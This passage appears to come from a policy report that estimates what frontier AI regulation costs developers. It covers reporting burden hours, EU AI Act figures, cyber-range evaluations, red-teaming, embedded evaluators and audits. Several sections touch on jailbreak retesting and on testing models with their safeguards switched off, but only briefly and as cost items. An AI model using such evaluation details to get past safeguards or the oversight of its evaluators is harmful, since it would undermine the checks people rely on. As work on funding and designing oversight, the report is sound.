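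Critics of regulation have also estimated the hours of work involved. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, used leading language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work for a frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, roughly the work of one full-time employee.

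AEI's estimate is close to The Future Society's, although the two organizations want opposite things. The Future Society's estimate of five people working for three months comes to about 2,500 hours for internal evaluation alone, while AEI's hours cover everything the RAISE Act requires. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California impact assessment, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000. A large developer would hardly notice that amount, even though the estimate comes from a critic who warned against dismissing compliance costs.

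The method deserves little confidence. In an earlier trial, described in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S*, the same author prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers under California privacy rules and a proposed federal reporting rule. For the California rule requiring risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave hours that implied about ten times the official cost over ten years, while ChatGPT's estimates were more conservative. The author took the models' generally higher answers as a sign that official estimates are too low. But the models had no records of what compliance had cost any company, so their answers cannot show that the official figures are wrong. The paper calls all the estimates, including the official ones, "heroic" and describes the models' contribution as a gut check.

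### The cost of a small public model

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring developers to publish a model instead of paperwork. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would also have to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months, so that outside researchers could develop safety methods on the analog and transfer them to the original. The analog would have 0.5–5% of the frontier model's parameters. It would be trained on the same data, partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. The developer would publish the analog's weights under an open licence.

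The team costed an analog with 8 billion parameters at Amazon's public cloud prices:

| Step | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Distillation from the frontier model | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 700 | $8,603 |
| Hosting and downloads for three years | – | $1,813 |
| Total | | $92,759 |

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate this cost at about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model, which implies a training budget of just over $90 million. Doubling the estimate to allow for staff raises it to about 0.2%.

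The $70,000 allowed for training looks much too low for the proposed duty. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a good rate for the hardware of the time, 5,700 chip-hours are enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens. Frontier models train on many trillions of tokens. Training the analog on 10 trillion would take almost sixty times as much computing and cost about $4 million at the same price per hour. An analog that used only some of its parameters for each token would cost several times less, but still far more than $70,000. Since the proposal calls for identical training data, the analog of a large frontier model would probably cost millions of dollars to train.

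An 8-billion-parameter analog meets the 0.5% minimum only if the original has no more than 1.6 trillion parameters. The table omits the security evaluation that the proposal requires before release and any revenue lost if customers or rivals use the analog. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, expect that loss to be small because the analog would be much less capable.

A cost of $4 million would be 0.4% of a $1 billion training run, so the correction does not make the duty prohibitively expensive. But it does mean the 0.1% figure is not evidence that safety rules are generally cheap. That figure also covers only one proposed duty, which no state or EU law imposes, so it cannot be used to estimate the cost of the testing and documents those laws require.

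### Why the 17% figure does not transfer

Some people in the debate cite a much higher figure, claiming that the EU AI Act adds 17% to the cost of developing AI. It comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) wrote for the European Commission before it proposed the Act. They estimated the cost of five requirements for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as deciding who gets into a school. The requirements cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness.

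Renda and colleagues took a typical AI product worth €170,000 and added up the yearly work it would need:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 343 hours of work at €32 an hour | €10,977 |
| A fifth of an additional employee | €12,800 |
| Security testing | €5,000 |
| Extra data | €500 |
| Total | €29,277 |

Dividing €29,277 by €170,000 gives 17.2%, which applies to a company that does none of this work already. Renda and colleagues lowered the figure to 11% for 2025 to account for what companies already do and for learning over time.

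The percentage was soon used without its conditions. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Its headline figure is 17.2% of €182 billion, the original study's highest forecast for all EU spending on AI from 2021 to 2025. CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led that study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the study expected only a tenth of AI systems to be high-risk, and that companies already following good practice would pay less than 17%. The first correction alone cuts €31 billion to about €3 billion.

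CEPS also explained where another popular figure came from, a €400,000 cost for a small business. Mueller's organisation had probably added €330,000, the top estimate for setting up a quality management system, to €71,400 for a year's maintenance. Only a company with no such system would pay the full amount.

Researchers still cite both figures. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the €400,000 figure and an overhead of "as much as 17%" for affected projects as evidence that companies have a reason to look for loopholes. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) write that complying with the Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total expense.

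The figure doesn't suit frontier models because it covers five requirements for systems in high-risk uses, while developers of general-purpose models have different duties under Articles 53 and 55. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model may have to meet the high-risk rules, but the cost of doing so is not part of the cost of training the model.

The calculation also doesn't work at that size. Renda and colleagues wanted a total for the whole economy, so they treated compliance costs as proportional to spending and counted a €340,000 system as two €170,000 units. This shortcut is workable for adding up thousands of small products, but applied to The Future Society's figure for GPT-4, it counts one model as about 2,700 units and gives a yearly compliance bill of €79 million. That is nearly twice The Future Society's estimate of a year's pay for everyone who built the model.

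## Official estimates of reporting hours

Government agencies usually estimate the cost of paperwork by multiplying three numbers:

*yearly cost = organisations that must report × hours each spends × hourly wage*

US federal agencies estimate the hours that reporting takes, known as burden hours, because the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 lets people ignore a federal questionnaire that the White House budget office has not cleared. Multiplying the hours per business by an hourly wage and the number of businesses gives a total cost, but each of the three numbers can be far off. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) gives an example from California, where economists working for the state expected a business to spend 120 hours on its first risk assessment under new privacy rules. They averaged the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers to get $56.40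 an hour, or $6,768 per business. The total was $354 million if all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law had to do an assessment, and $89 million if only a quarter did. Hiring cybersecurity consultants at $148 an hour would raise the cost per business to $17,760.

### The federal reporting rule

The closest thing to an official estimate for frontier developers comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report every quarter (Federal Register, 2024).

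A company would have had to email BIS if it was running a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the company's training plans, its protection of model weights and the results of its red-teaming. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. The rule would have required companies to report red-teaming results but not to do any red-teaming, so its cost would have been almost purely administrative.

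BIS estimated that the new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. With 15 companies, the average would be 333 hours a year each, or 83 hours a quarter, which is about a week's work for two people. Because 15 is the top of the range, 333 hours is the lowest possible average, and with five companies it would be 1,000 hours.

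The proposal does not break down the hours by task or include a wage. BIS would have struggled to give a precise estimate because it had not yet finalized its questions and reserved the right to ask about topics beyond those in the rule.

The California assessment uses a wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers, at which 333 hours cost $33,500. A training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a January 2026 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. For a company that trains one such model a year, the reports would therefore have cost about 0.03% as much as the training run.

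BIS appears never to have finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The bureau's spring 2025 agenda still placed the rule at the final stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, continues to list it as proposed in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

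No quarterly reports exist to check the estimate against. In January 2024, however, BIS had sent a mandatory survey on the same subjects to companies it had identified as developing such models. The time those companies took to answer would have been better evidence than a forecast, but BIS did not include it in the proposal.

### Objections from industry

Three trade associations told BIS on 11 October 2024 that the estimate was too low. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) states that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) made the same objection, based on its members' experience. None of the three offered its own figure, although some of their members had presumably answered the January survey and could have counted the hours.

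The most useful objection is in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), which lists the staff a company would have to coordinate: those who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, plus the lawyers who support them. Split evenly among these five teams, 83 hours a quarter gives each about two working days. That looks tight for a first report on a new model but generous for a quarter in which a company would only have had to confirm that nothing had changed. The Chamber also called 333 hours a "maximum", but the arithmetic makes it a minimum.

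All three associations used the objection to argue for reporting once or twice a year instead of four times, so they had a reason to present the burden as heavy. Others wanted BIS to ask for more information. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended expanding the quarterly reports to give a truer picture of red-teaming and safety practices.

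The leading developers objected less than the associations did. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, reviewed the developers' comments and found that none opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Bullock thought the rule required little beyond an email or two every few months. That describes the notification fairly but understates the work of answering the questions that would have followed.

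In PYMNTS's *Proposed Commerce Dept AI Rule Could Hike Costs for Small Businesses*, Peko Wan, co-chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, gave a much higher estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year in staff costs. The article does not explain how Wan arrived at the range. At the lawyers' wage, that amount would pay for 5,700 to 8,100 hours, or three to four people working full time on the reports. Wan was discussing start-ups and small businesses, while BIS expected the rule to cover only well-resourced technology companies.

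The associations also raised the risk of a leak, which burden hours don't include. The answers would have included details of how a company protects its most valuable models, and BIS planned to receive the initial notifications by email. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately would not help if an intruder got into the inbox. BIS promised to keep the information confidential, but a leak could cost a developer far more than the staff time spent on reporting.

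### Chatbot estimates and past errors

The BIS rule was also the federal rule in Rinehart's chatbot trial. For the first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, which is below the official estimate. Grok estimated 380, which is 14% above it, and Claude estimated 1,140. Only Claude's estimate gives much support to Rinehart's conclusion that official estimates are too low.

The answers about this one rule differ by a factor of four, which is a reason for caution. The official estimate had also been public for six months when Rinehart published the results, so a chatbot whose answer came close to it may simply have reproduced it. Rinehart took the idea for the trial from a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who used interviews to simulate 1,052 real people and measured how well the simulations matched their attitudes and behaviour. A comparable test here would interview compliance staff at frontier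 developers and compare the simulated hours with the hours they actually worked. Without that test, the three numbers remain guesses, and BIS never finished writing the questionnaire they are about.

Official estimates have a poor record too. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 200 official burden estimates. In 76 cases, the agency that made the estimate had not converted the hours into dollars, an omission also found in the BIS proposal. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. We can't tell from these cases whether large underestimates or large overestimates are more common, so they don't justify applying a standard correction to BIS's 333 hours.

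The table below puts the competing estimates on the same scale. It assumes one $100 million training run a year and values hours at the lawyers' wage. Wan's figures were already in dollars and needed no conversion.

| Estimate | Hours per company per year | Yearly cost | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 | $28,200 | 0.03% |
| BIS, 15 companies | 333 | $33,500 | 0.03% |
| Grok | 380 | $38,200 | 0.04% |
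| BIS, if only 5 companies qualified | 1,000 | $100,600 | 0.10% |
| Claude | 1,140 | $114,700 | 0.11% |
| Wan | 5,700–8,100 (implied) | $570,000–$815,500 | 0.57–0.82% |

Even the highest estimate is below 1% of the cost of the training run. To reach 1%, a company would have to spend about 9,900 hours a year on the reports, thirty times the BIS estimate. Reaching 1% of Anthropic's research and development spending at its 2026 rate would take nearly 1,000 people working only on the reports. BIS may well have been wrong by a factor of three or even ten, but quarterly reports would still not be a significant part of a frontier budget.

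### Costs to the state and costs to developers

Legislatures also produce fiscal analyses of AI bills, but these cover the government's own budget rather than the cost to developers. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 in July 2025, it marked the bill "Fiscal: Yes". In its analysis of the earlier bill, *SB 1047* (2024), it wrote only "keyed fiscal" under fiscal effect. Both labels mean that the bill could affect state finances and needs a further hearing for that reason. Whether a bill carries such a label does not indicate how much it would cost developers.

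In SB 53, for example, one potentially large expense for the state was CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. Under the version before the committee, a group of experts would estimate the cluster's cost, and it would go ahead only if the legislature funded it. That spending is unrelated to writing safety frameworks. The duties on developers created a smaller set of public tasks, such as receiving and reviewing incident reports.

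The committee called developers' costs under SB 1047 "not onerous". It argued that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, and that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. These are good reasons to expect a low compliance share and a low incremental cost, but they don't quantify either.

Fees can shift costs from the state to developers. Under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, a new state division would have reviewed developers' yearly certificates, accredited their auditors, and charged fees to cover its reasonable costs. New York charges large developers for its oversight office, so a fiscal note could correctly report almost no net cost to the state even though developers paid for the whole office.

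This charge could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* gives a rough idea of what a small regulator costs by citing a proposed California board to set standards for children's use of AI, which would have cost the state $7.5 million to $15 million a year. If ten developers split the bill for an office of that size equally, each would pay $750,000 to $1.5 million a year, more than twenty times the cost of BIS's 333 hours. The number of developers is an assumption, and each would pay more if there were fewer.

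There seems to be no official estimate of the hours needed for the transparency and incident reports that state laws now require, or for the EU's required documentation of general-purpose models. The nearest substitutes are The Future Society's estimate of €30,000 for documentation and AEI's chatbot estimate for the RAISE Act. AEI's lowest figure is about three times BIS's 333 hours, which is to be expected because the RAISE Act also requires a safety framework.

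The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Somebody could write that in a day. Finding out what happened might take weeks, but a developer that has lost control of a model would investigate even without the law.

A transparency report is longer. Under the same version, a developer had to publish the results of its risk assessments, describe what it had done about the risks and disclose how much access outside assessors had before release. It could reuse earlier answers if its reasoning had not materially changed. Most of the expense therefore comes from the testing rather than the report, at least for a developer that already tests its models. Filing similar documents in several states adds some hours.

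### Automating the paperwork

AI may reduce these costs. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that future AI systems will do a growing share of compliance work, including running safety tests, watching for incidents, drafting transparency reports, following changes in the law and corresponding with regulators. Its two authors agree on this although they describe themselves as being on opposite sides of the debate over regulation. If the rules stay the same, the cost of complying with them should then fall. The paper cites a precedent from climate policy. Power companies' costs under the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan turned out much lower than first estimated, largely because renewable energy kept getting cheaper.

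Lawmakers cannot simply assume that the tools will arrive in time. The two authors therefore propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a law until the technology can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, the weights of models that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would cover only models that took more than $10 million of computing to train, and would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met four conditions:

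- It can determine whether the law covers a given model.
- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of models and wrongly clears no more than 1%.
- Every company under the law can buy it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that a person can read and check.

The numbers are placeholders. A compute threshold limits the duty to companies that can afford it, while the trigger also limits how much each company has to pay. At $10,000 per test, testing would cost at most 0.1% of the computing bill, even for the smallest model covered.

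The risk is that dangerous models arrive before the test does, so the law is not in effect when it is most needed. The two authors acknowledge this and say the choice depends on whether lawmakers worry more about acting too early or too late. They also accept that it is difficult to measure how much a tool would save companies.

The accuracy condition is also a problem, because showing that a test wrongly clears no more than 1% of models requires knowing which models really help a novice make a pathogen. Finding that out currently takes expensive work by human experts, which the automated test is supposed to replace. The Secretary would need many results from such expert work before the law could take effect.

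A trigger also creates mixed incentives. The two authors expect it to encourage companies to build compliance tools by promising them a future market. This makes sense for an independent software company that wants to sell such a tool. But a frontier developer, which probably has the best models for building one, would bring its own legal duties into force sooner by doing so. Governments could address this by paying for the tool, and the paper suggests subsidised computing and advance purchase commitments.

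Some tasks would stay expensive. Software agents cannot guard a data centre, and some red-teaming depends on people inventing new attacks. An AI system could assemble a draft from five departments in minutes, but the Chamber's list of teams suggests that managers would still have to agree on what the company tells the government.

Automating reports like the BIS ones would hardly change the compliance share, because eliminating all 333 hours would save only 0.03% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Automation could save more on testing, which accounted for about half of GPT-4's compliance cost in The Future Society's model. It could not shorten a waiting period set by law, such as a six-month delay before developers may release the weights of their most advanced models, which is one of the paper's examples.

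## What evaluations, red-teaming and audits cost in practice

The Future Society had to assume what evaluations cost, but testers have since published the prices of some of their tests. One automated test usually costs between $10 and a few thousand dollars. Paying people to design tests, attack a model by hand or inspect a developer from the inside costs far more, and the evidence on those prices is weaker.

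### Running an automated test

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range". A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its fastest run cost about $50. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

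A single run proves little, because a model can succeed or fail by luck. If the average run cost as much as the median one, AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000, and its eleven completed runs of GPT-6 Astra would add about $4,700. These figures may be slightly low, because two conditions could have shortened the runs. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as testers usually do when measuring capability, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

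Testing a model that fails can cost more than testing one that succeeds, because the failing model keeps going until it reaches a limit. On an earlier range, The Last Ones, AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, a model that used its full allowance in every run would cost $2,000 to test.

Academic benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, cost similar amounts. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Each run tests one agent on one benchmark, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 runs at about $46,000, or $190 each. The cost of a run varies widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper that introduced the project, gives an average of $13 per run for a benchmark of scientific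 tasks. The researchers decided not to test Claude Opus 4.1 on a web-browsing benchmark because that would have cost about $20,000.

Software tasks fall in between. *EarlyEval* (2026), using prices from a public leaderboard, reports that one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, costs several hundred dollars. A pass through a version with images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents with several users handle private information, cost $1,549 to run on eight models, with three system designs and three repeats.

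| Test | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | One agent, on average | $13 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | One median run | $168 |
| All benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* | One agent on one benchmark, on average | $190 |
| Privacy tasks, *PiSAs* | One model, all designs and repeats, on average | $194 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | One median run | $429 |
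| Software tasks with images, *EarlyEval* | One pass, most expensive model | Over $2,200 |
| Web browsing, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | One model, estimated and never run | $20,000 |

An academic team declined to spend $20,000, which is about 0.0001% of Anthropic's annual R&D spending at its 2026 rate. Costs like this are a much bigger obstacle for independent researchers than for the companies whose models they want to test.

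A developer spends much more in total than any row in the table shows, because it runs many tests on many versions of a model. Suppose it has 30 benchmarks that each cost $2,200 per pass, and it runs each one five times on each of ten versions during training. Those 1,500 passes would cost $3.3 million, more than twice The Future Society's whole compliance estimate for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. At the same price, $10 million of computing would cover about 4,500 passes. A developer testing its own models would pay less, because it pays for chips and electricity rather than the retail price, unless it would otherwise have used those chips to serve paying customers.

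Spending more per test does not reliably improve the measurement. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared the same models at different levels of reasoning effort, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 cases. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's best performance therefore has to try several settings, which multiplies the number of runs.

Run prices also go out of date quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a $20,000 test would cost about $1,500 a year later, using a newer model that performed equally well. Last year's tests should therefore become cheap. But safety duties apply to the newest models, and testers give those models longer and harder tasks, so the trend is a poor reason to expect the yearly testing bill to fall.

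Researchers are also trying to make tests cheaper. *EarlyEval* proposes predicting the outcome of an agent's attempt before it finishes, and AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that ends a test once the result is precise or stable enough. Researchers who propose cheaper methods have a reason to report expensive tests, while AISI's $168 figure was newsworthy because it showed how little an attack on a company might cost. Neither kind of published price comes from a random sample of the tests that developers run internally.

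### Building the test

The $168 covers only the use of the model, not the five months it took to design, build and secure Zero Energy. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Other published prices also leave out the cost of creating the tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, calculates a model's cost per task by dividing the total cost of running its tests by the number of tasks, which excludes the cost of having people write and check those tasks.

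If five specialists worked on Zero Energy full time for five months, they would cost about $960,000, based on The Future Society's salary figure of about $460,000 a year for a red-team researcher. That is as much as roughly 5,700 median runs. AISI has not said that the team had five people, and British government salaries are usually far lower than Californian ones, but staff would still cost more than the runs after any plausible correction.

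The cost per model depends on how long the test stays useful. A total of $960,000 comes to $48,000 per model over twenty models, but $480,000 over two. Cyber ranges are becoming outdated quickly. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026, and AISI then built a series of harder ranges. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the hardest, Zero Energy, the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Zero Energy can still show when weaker models reach the same level, but distinguishing between the top models now requires paying for a replacement.

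A test with several levels of difficulty can last longer. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, gave GPT-6 Astra three sets of challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates for FrontierCyber, the set that uses real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
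| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Neither model solved any elite challenges, so the set can still measure stronger models, and Irregular can spread the cost of building it over more of them. But difficulty is hard to grade. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's worst results below the elite level were on the easy ones. Finding out whether this reflects chance or poor labels would require paying for more challenges or more repeats.

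Building the test in advance also shortens the time testers need with a new model. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI launched it. The Future Society had assumed that an external evaluation of a very large model would take three months. That could still be right for a full evaluation, which covers many more risks, but the four-day test suggests that testers can do much of the slow work before the model exists. An evaluation can therefore delay a release by much less time than the whole project takes.

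### Human red-teamers and laboratory trials

Human work costs more because each new model requires paying for experts' time again. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack on The Last Ones range. At $148 an hour, the consultants' rate in the California privacy assessment, one attempt would cost about $3,000. Using ten experts to check how hard the range is for people would cost a modest $30,000 or so.

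Open-ended red-teaming takes longer because the experts have to invent attacks as well as carry them out. Suppose a team of twenty people spent four weeks trying to make a model help with a serious crime. The team would cost $1.2 million at the $3,000 a day that The Future Society assumed for each outside expert, or about $470,000 at $148 an hour. Specialists in nuclear or biological weapons may well charge more than cybersecurity consultants, and developers also have to supervise them and secure the results.

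Automation can let developers reuse human testers' work. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that testers had found in earlier rounds, and also ran new rounds of red-teaming with automated attackers. Once an expert has found an attack, the developer can repeat it on every later model for little more than the cost of computing. It is still expensive to find kinds of attack that nobody has tried.

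OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour included a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems and costs several hundred dollars to run once, or very roughly $1 a problem. At that price, the 54,000 tasks would cost about $54,000, though the real figure could be several times higher or lower, depending on how long the tasks were. Human review would cost far more. Even at five minutes a task, it would take 4,500 hours and cost about $670,000 at the consultants' rate.

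Some questions still require experiments on people. An automated quiz can't show whether AI models help untrained people carry out a core set of biology tasks, because a model may describe the right procedure without being able to guide a beginner through it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that the models made no significant difference.

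If each participant in such a trial worked 100 hours at $30 an hour, their pay would total $459,000. Doubling this to cover the laboratory, materials and supervisors gives about $920,000. The hours, pay rate and doubling are assumptions, chosen only to show the order of magnitude. A developer that ran the trial for four models a year would spend $3.7 million, or about 0.02% of Anthropic's yearly research and development budget.

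The trial tested AI models from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the results appeared in February 2026. If a law required a new trial before each release, the delay could cost a developer far more than the laboratory work. None of the state laws or the EU rules requires such a trial.

### Who pays outside evaluators and auditors

An outside evaluation costs the developer less when someone else pays for it. British taxpayers pay AISI's staff, so OpenAI does not have to finance five months of work on a cyber range, though it still has to provide a version of the model without safeguards and people who can answer questions. California's SB 53 prescribes no particular tests, so it didn't oblige OpenAI to give AISI or Irregular access. The EU Code does call for outside evaluators, so OpenAI might be able to count some of the same work towards its European duties.

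An evaluator's total budget is an upper limit on what it costs to evaluate one developer, because the budget covers every model the organisation tests, as well as research and public tools such as optstop. A hypothetical institute with 100 staff at $600,000 each, including overheads, would cost $60 million a year. Even if Anthropic alone paid for all of it, that would be 0.3% of the company's research and development spending. The largest developers can therefore afford to finance outside evaluation, but a small non-profit evaluator would find it much harder to raise the money from donors.

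Private evaluators usually work for the companies whose models they examine. In *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Johnson (2026) describes conflicts of interest as one of the main problems facing California's lawmakers. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to please it. Evaluations can look cheap as a result, because a developer can choose the tester that charges the least or asks the narrowest questions.

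California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law lists prices. Stricter standards could raise prices by excluding some auditors, while a public register could lower them by making the rest easier to compare. The range in *Frontier AI Auditing*, from $300,000 to several million dollars a year, is still a forecast.

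Growing demand for audits will probably raise their price at first. Johnson reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Developers, governments and auditors would compete for the same specialists. An audit that costs $1 million today could cost much more if several jurisdictions made it compulsory in the same year, at least until more people had trained for the work.

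*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) goes beyond occasional audits and recommends independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. Automated tests suit this well because a developer can rerun them for the price of computing. Repeated visits by human auditors suit it poorly because the auditors would have to get to know the company again each time, which is one practical argument for keeping them there permanently.

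### Embedded evaluators and California's AB 1

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with ongoing access to its models and staff. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. Newsom asked a group of experts whether California should require developers to have evaluators on site, and a bill followed on 7 December.

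AB 1 would strengthen SB 53 and have the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). It would define these developers as companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, replacing SB 53's test of $500 million in revenue. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB*, a commentary that endorses the bill, that AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

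Salaries would dominate the cost. The following example assumes that each evaluator earns $460,000, The Future Society's figure for a red-team researcher, and that benefits, management and office costs add 30%. It also assumes that the developer assigns one equally expensive employee to help every two evaluators, and provides $100,000 of computing per evaluator:

*$600,000 for the evaluator + $300,000 for the developer's staff + $100,000 for computing = $1 million a year*

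AB 1's minimum research budget and Anthropic's budget give very different shares:

| Evaluators | Yearly cost | Share of a $100 million research budget | Share of a $1 billion research budget | Share of Anthropic's $19.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $4 million | 4% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 10 | $10 million | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 30 | $30 million | 30% | 3% | 0.15% |

The team sizes are invented, though they hardly affect the result for a company like Anthropic. Doubling every salary in the ten-person example would raise the cost to $19 million, still only 0.1% of its research and development spending. But team size matters a great deal for a company just above the $100 million line. The state could avoid a heavy burden by assigning such a company one or two evaluators, or by sharing a team between several companies.

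Bauer-Kahan's summary does not specify who would pay the evaluators. If the state paid them from general taxation, the developer in this example would still spend $400,000 per evaluator on its own staff and computing. If the state recovered its spending through fees, as New York does for its oversight office, the developer would pay the full $1 million, 2.5 times as much. Charging fees need not make the evaluators less independent, because the state would still assign them and the developer couldn't reward a lenient one with another contract.

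For some companies, part of this cost would not be new. Anthropic has already committed to embedded evaluators, so AB 1 would add only the cost of what the state required beyond that commitment. A developer that relies on brief outside tests before each release would have to pay for nearly the whole team. But evaluators who already know the company might replace some of those tests, or do the groundwork for the yearly audit in Illinois if Illinois accepted their findings.

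Other parts of AB 1 would also require staff. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it, so they would need the tests ready earlier. They would also have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The one-hour limit requires somebody qualified to be available at all times. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time employees, and more realistically five to allow for holidays. Using The Future Society's figure of about $216,000 for the salary of a legal or operations officer, five would cost about $1.1 million a year. A large developer probably has engineers on call already and could train some of them to make the report, which would reduce the added cost to a small fraction of that.

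## What it costs to secure model weights and test environments

The cost of testing a model is mostly salaries and computing time. Protecting one can also require special buildings and chips, and it can slow down every researcher who works with the model. Companies and governments have published few prices for these measures. No current law requires protection against the most capable foreign states, but the available figures suggest that if one did, security would cost far more than paperwork and testing.

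### What a thief gains

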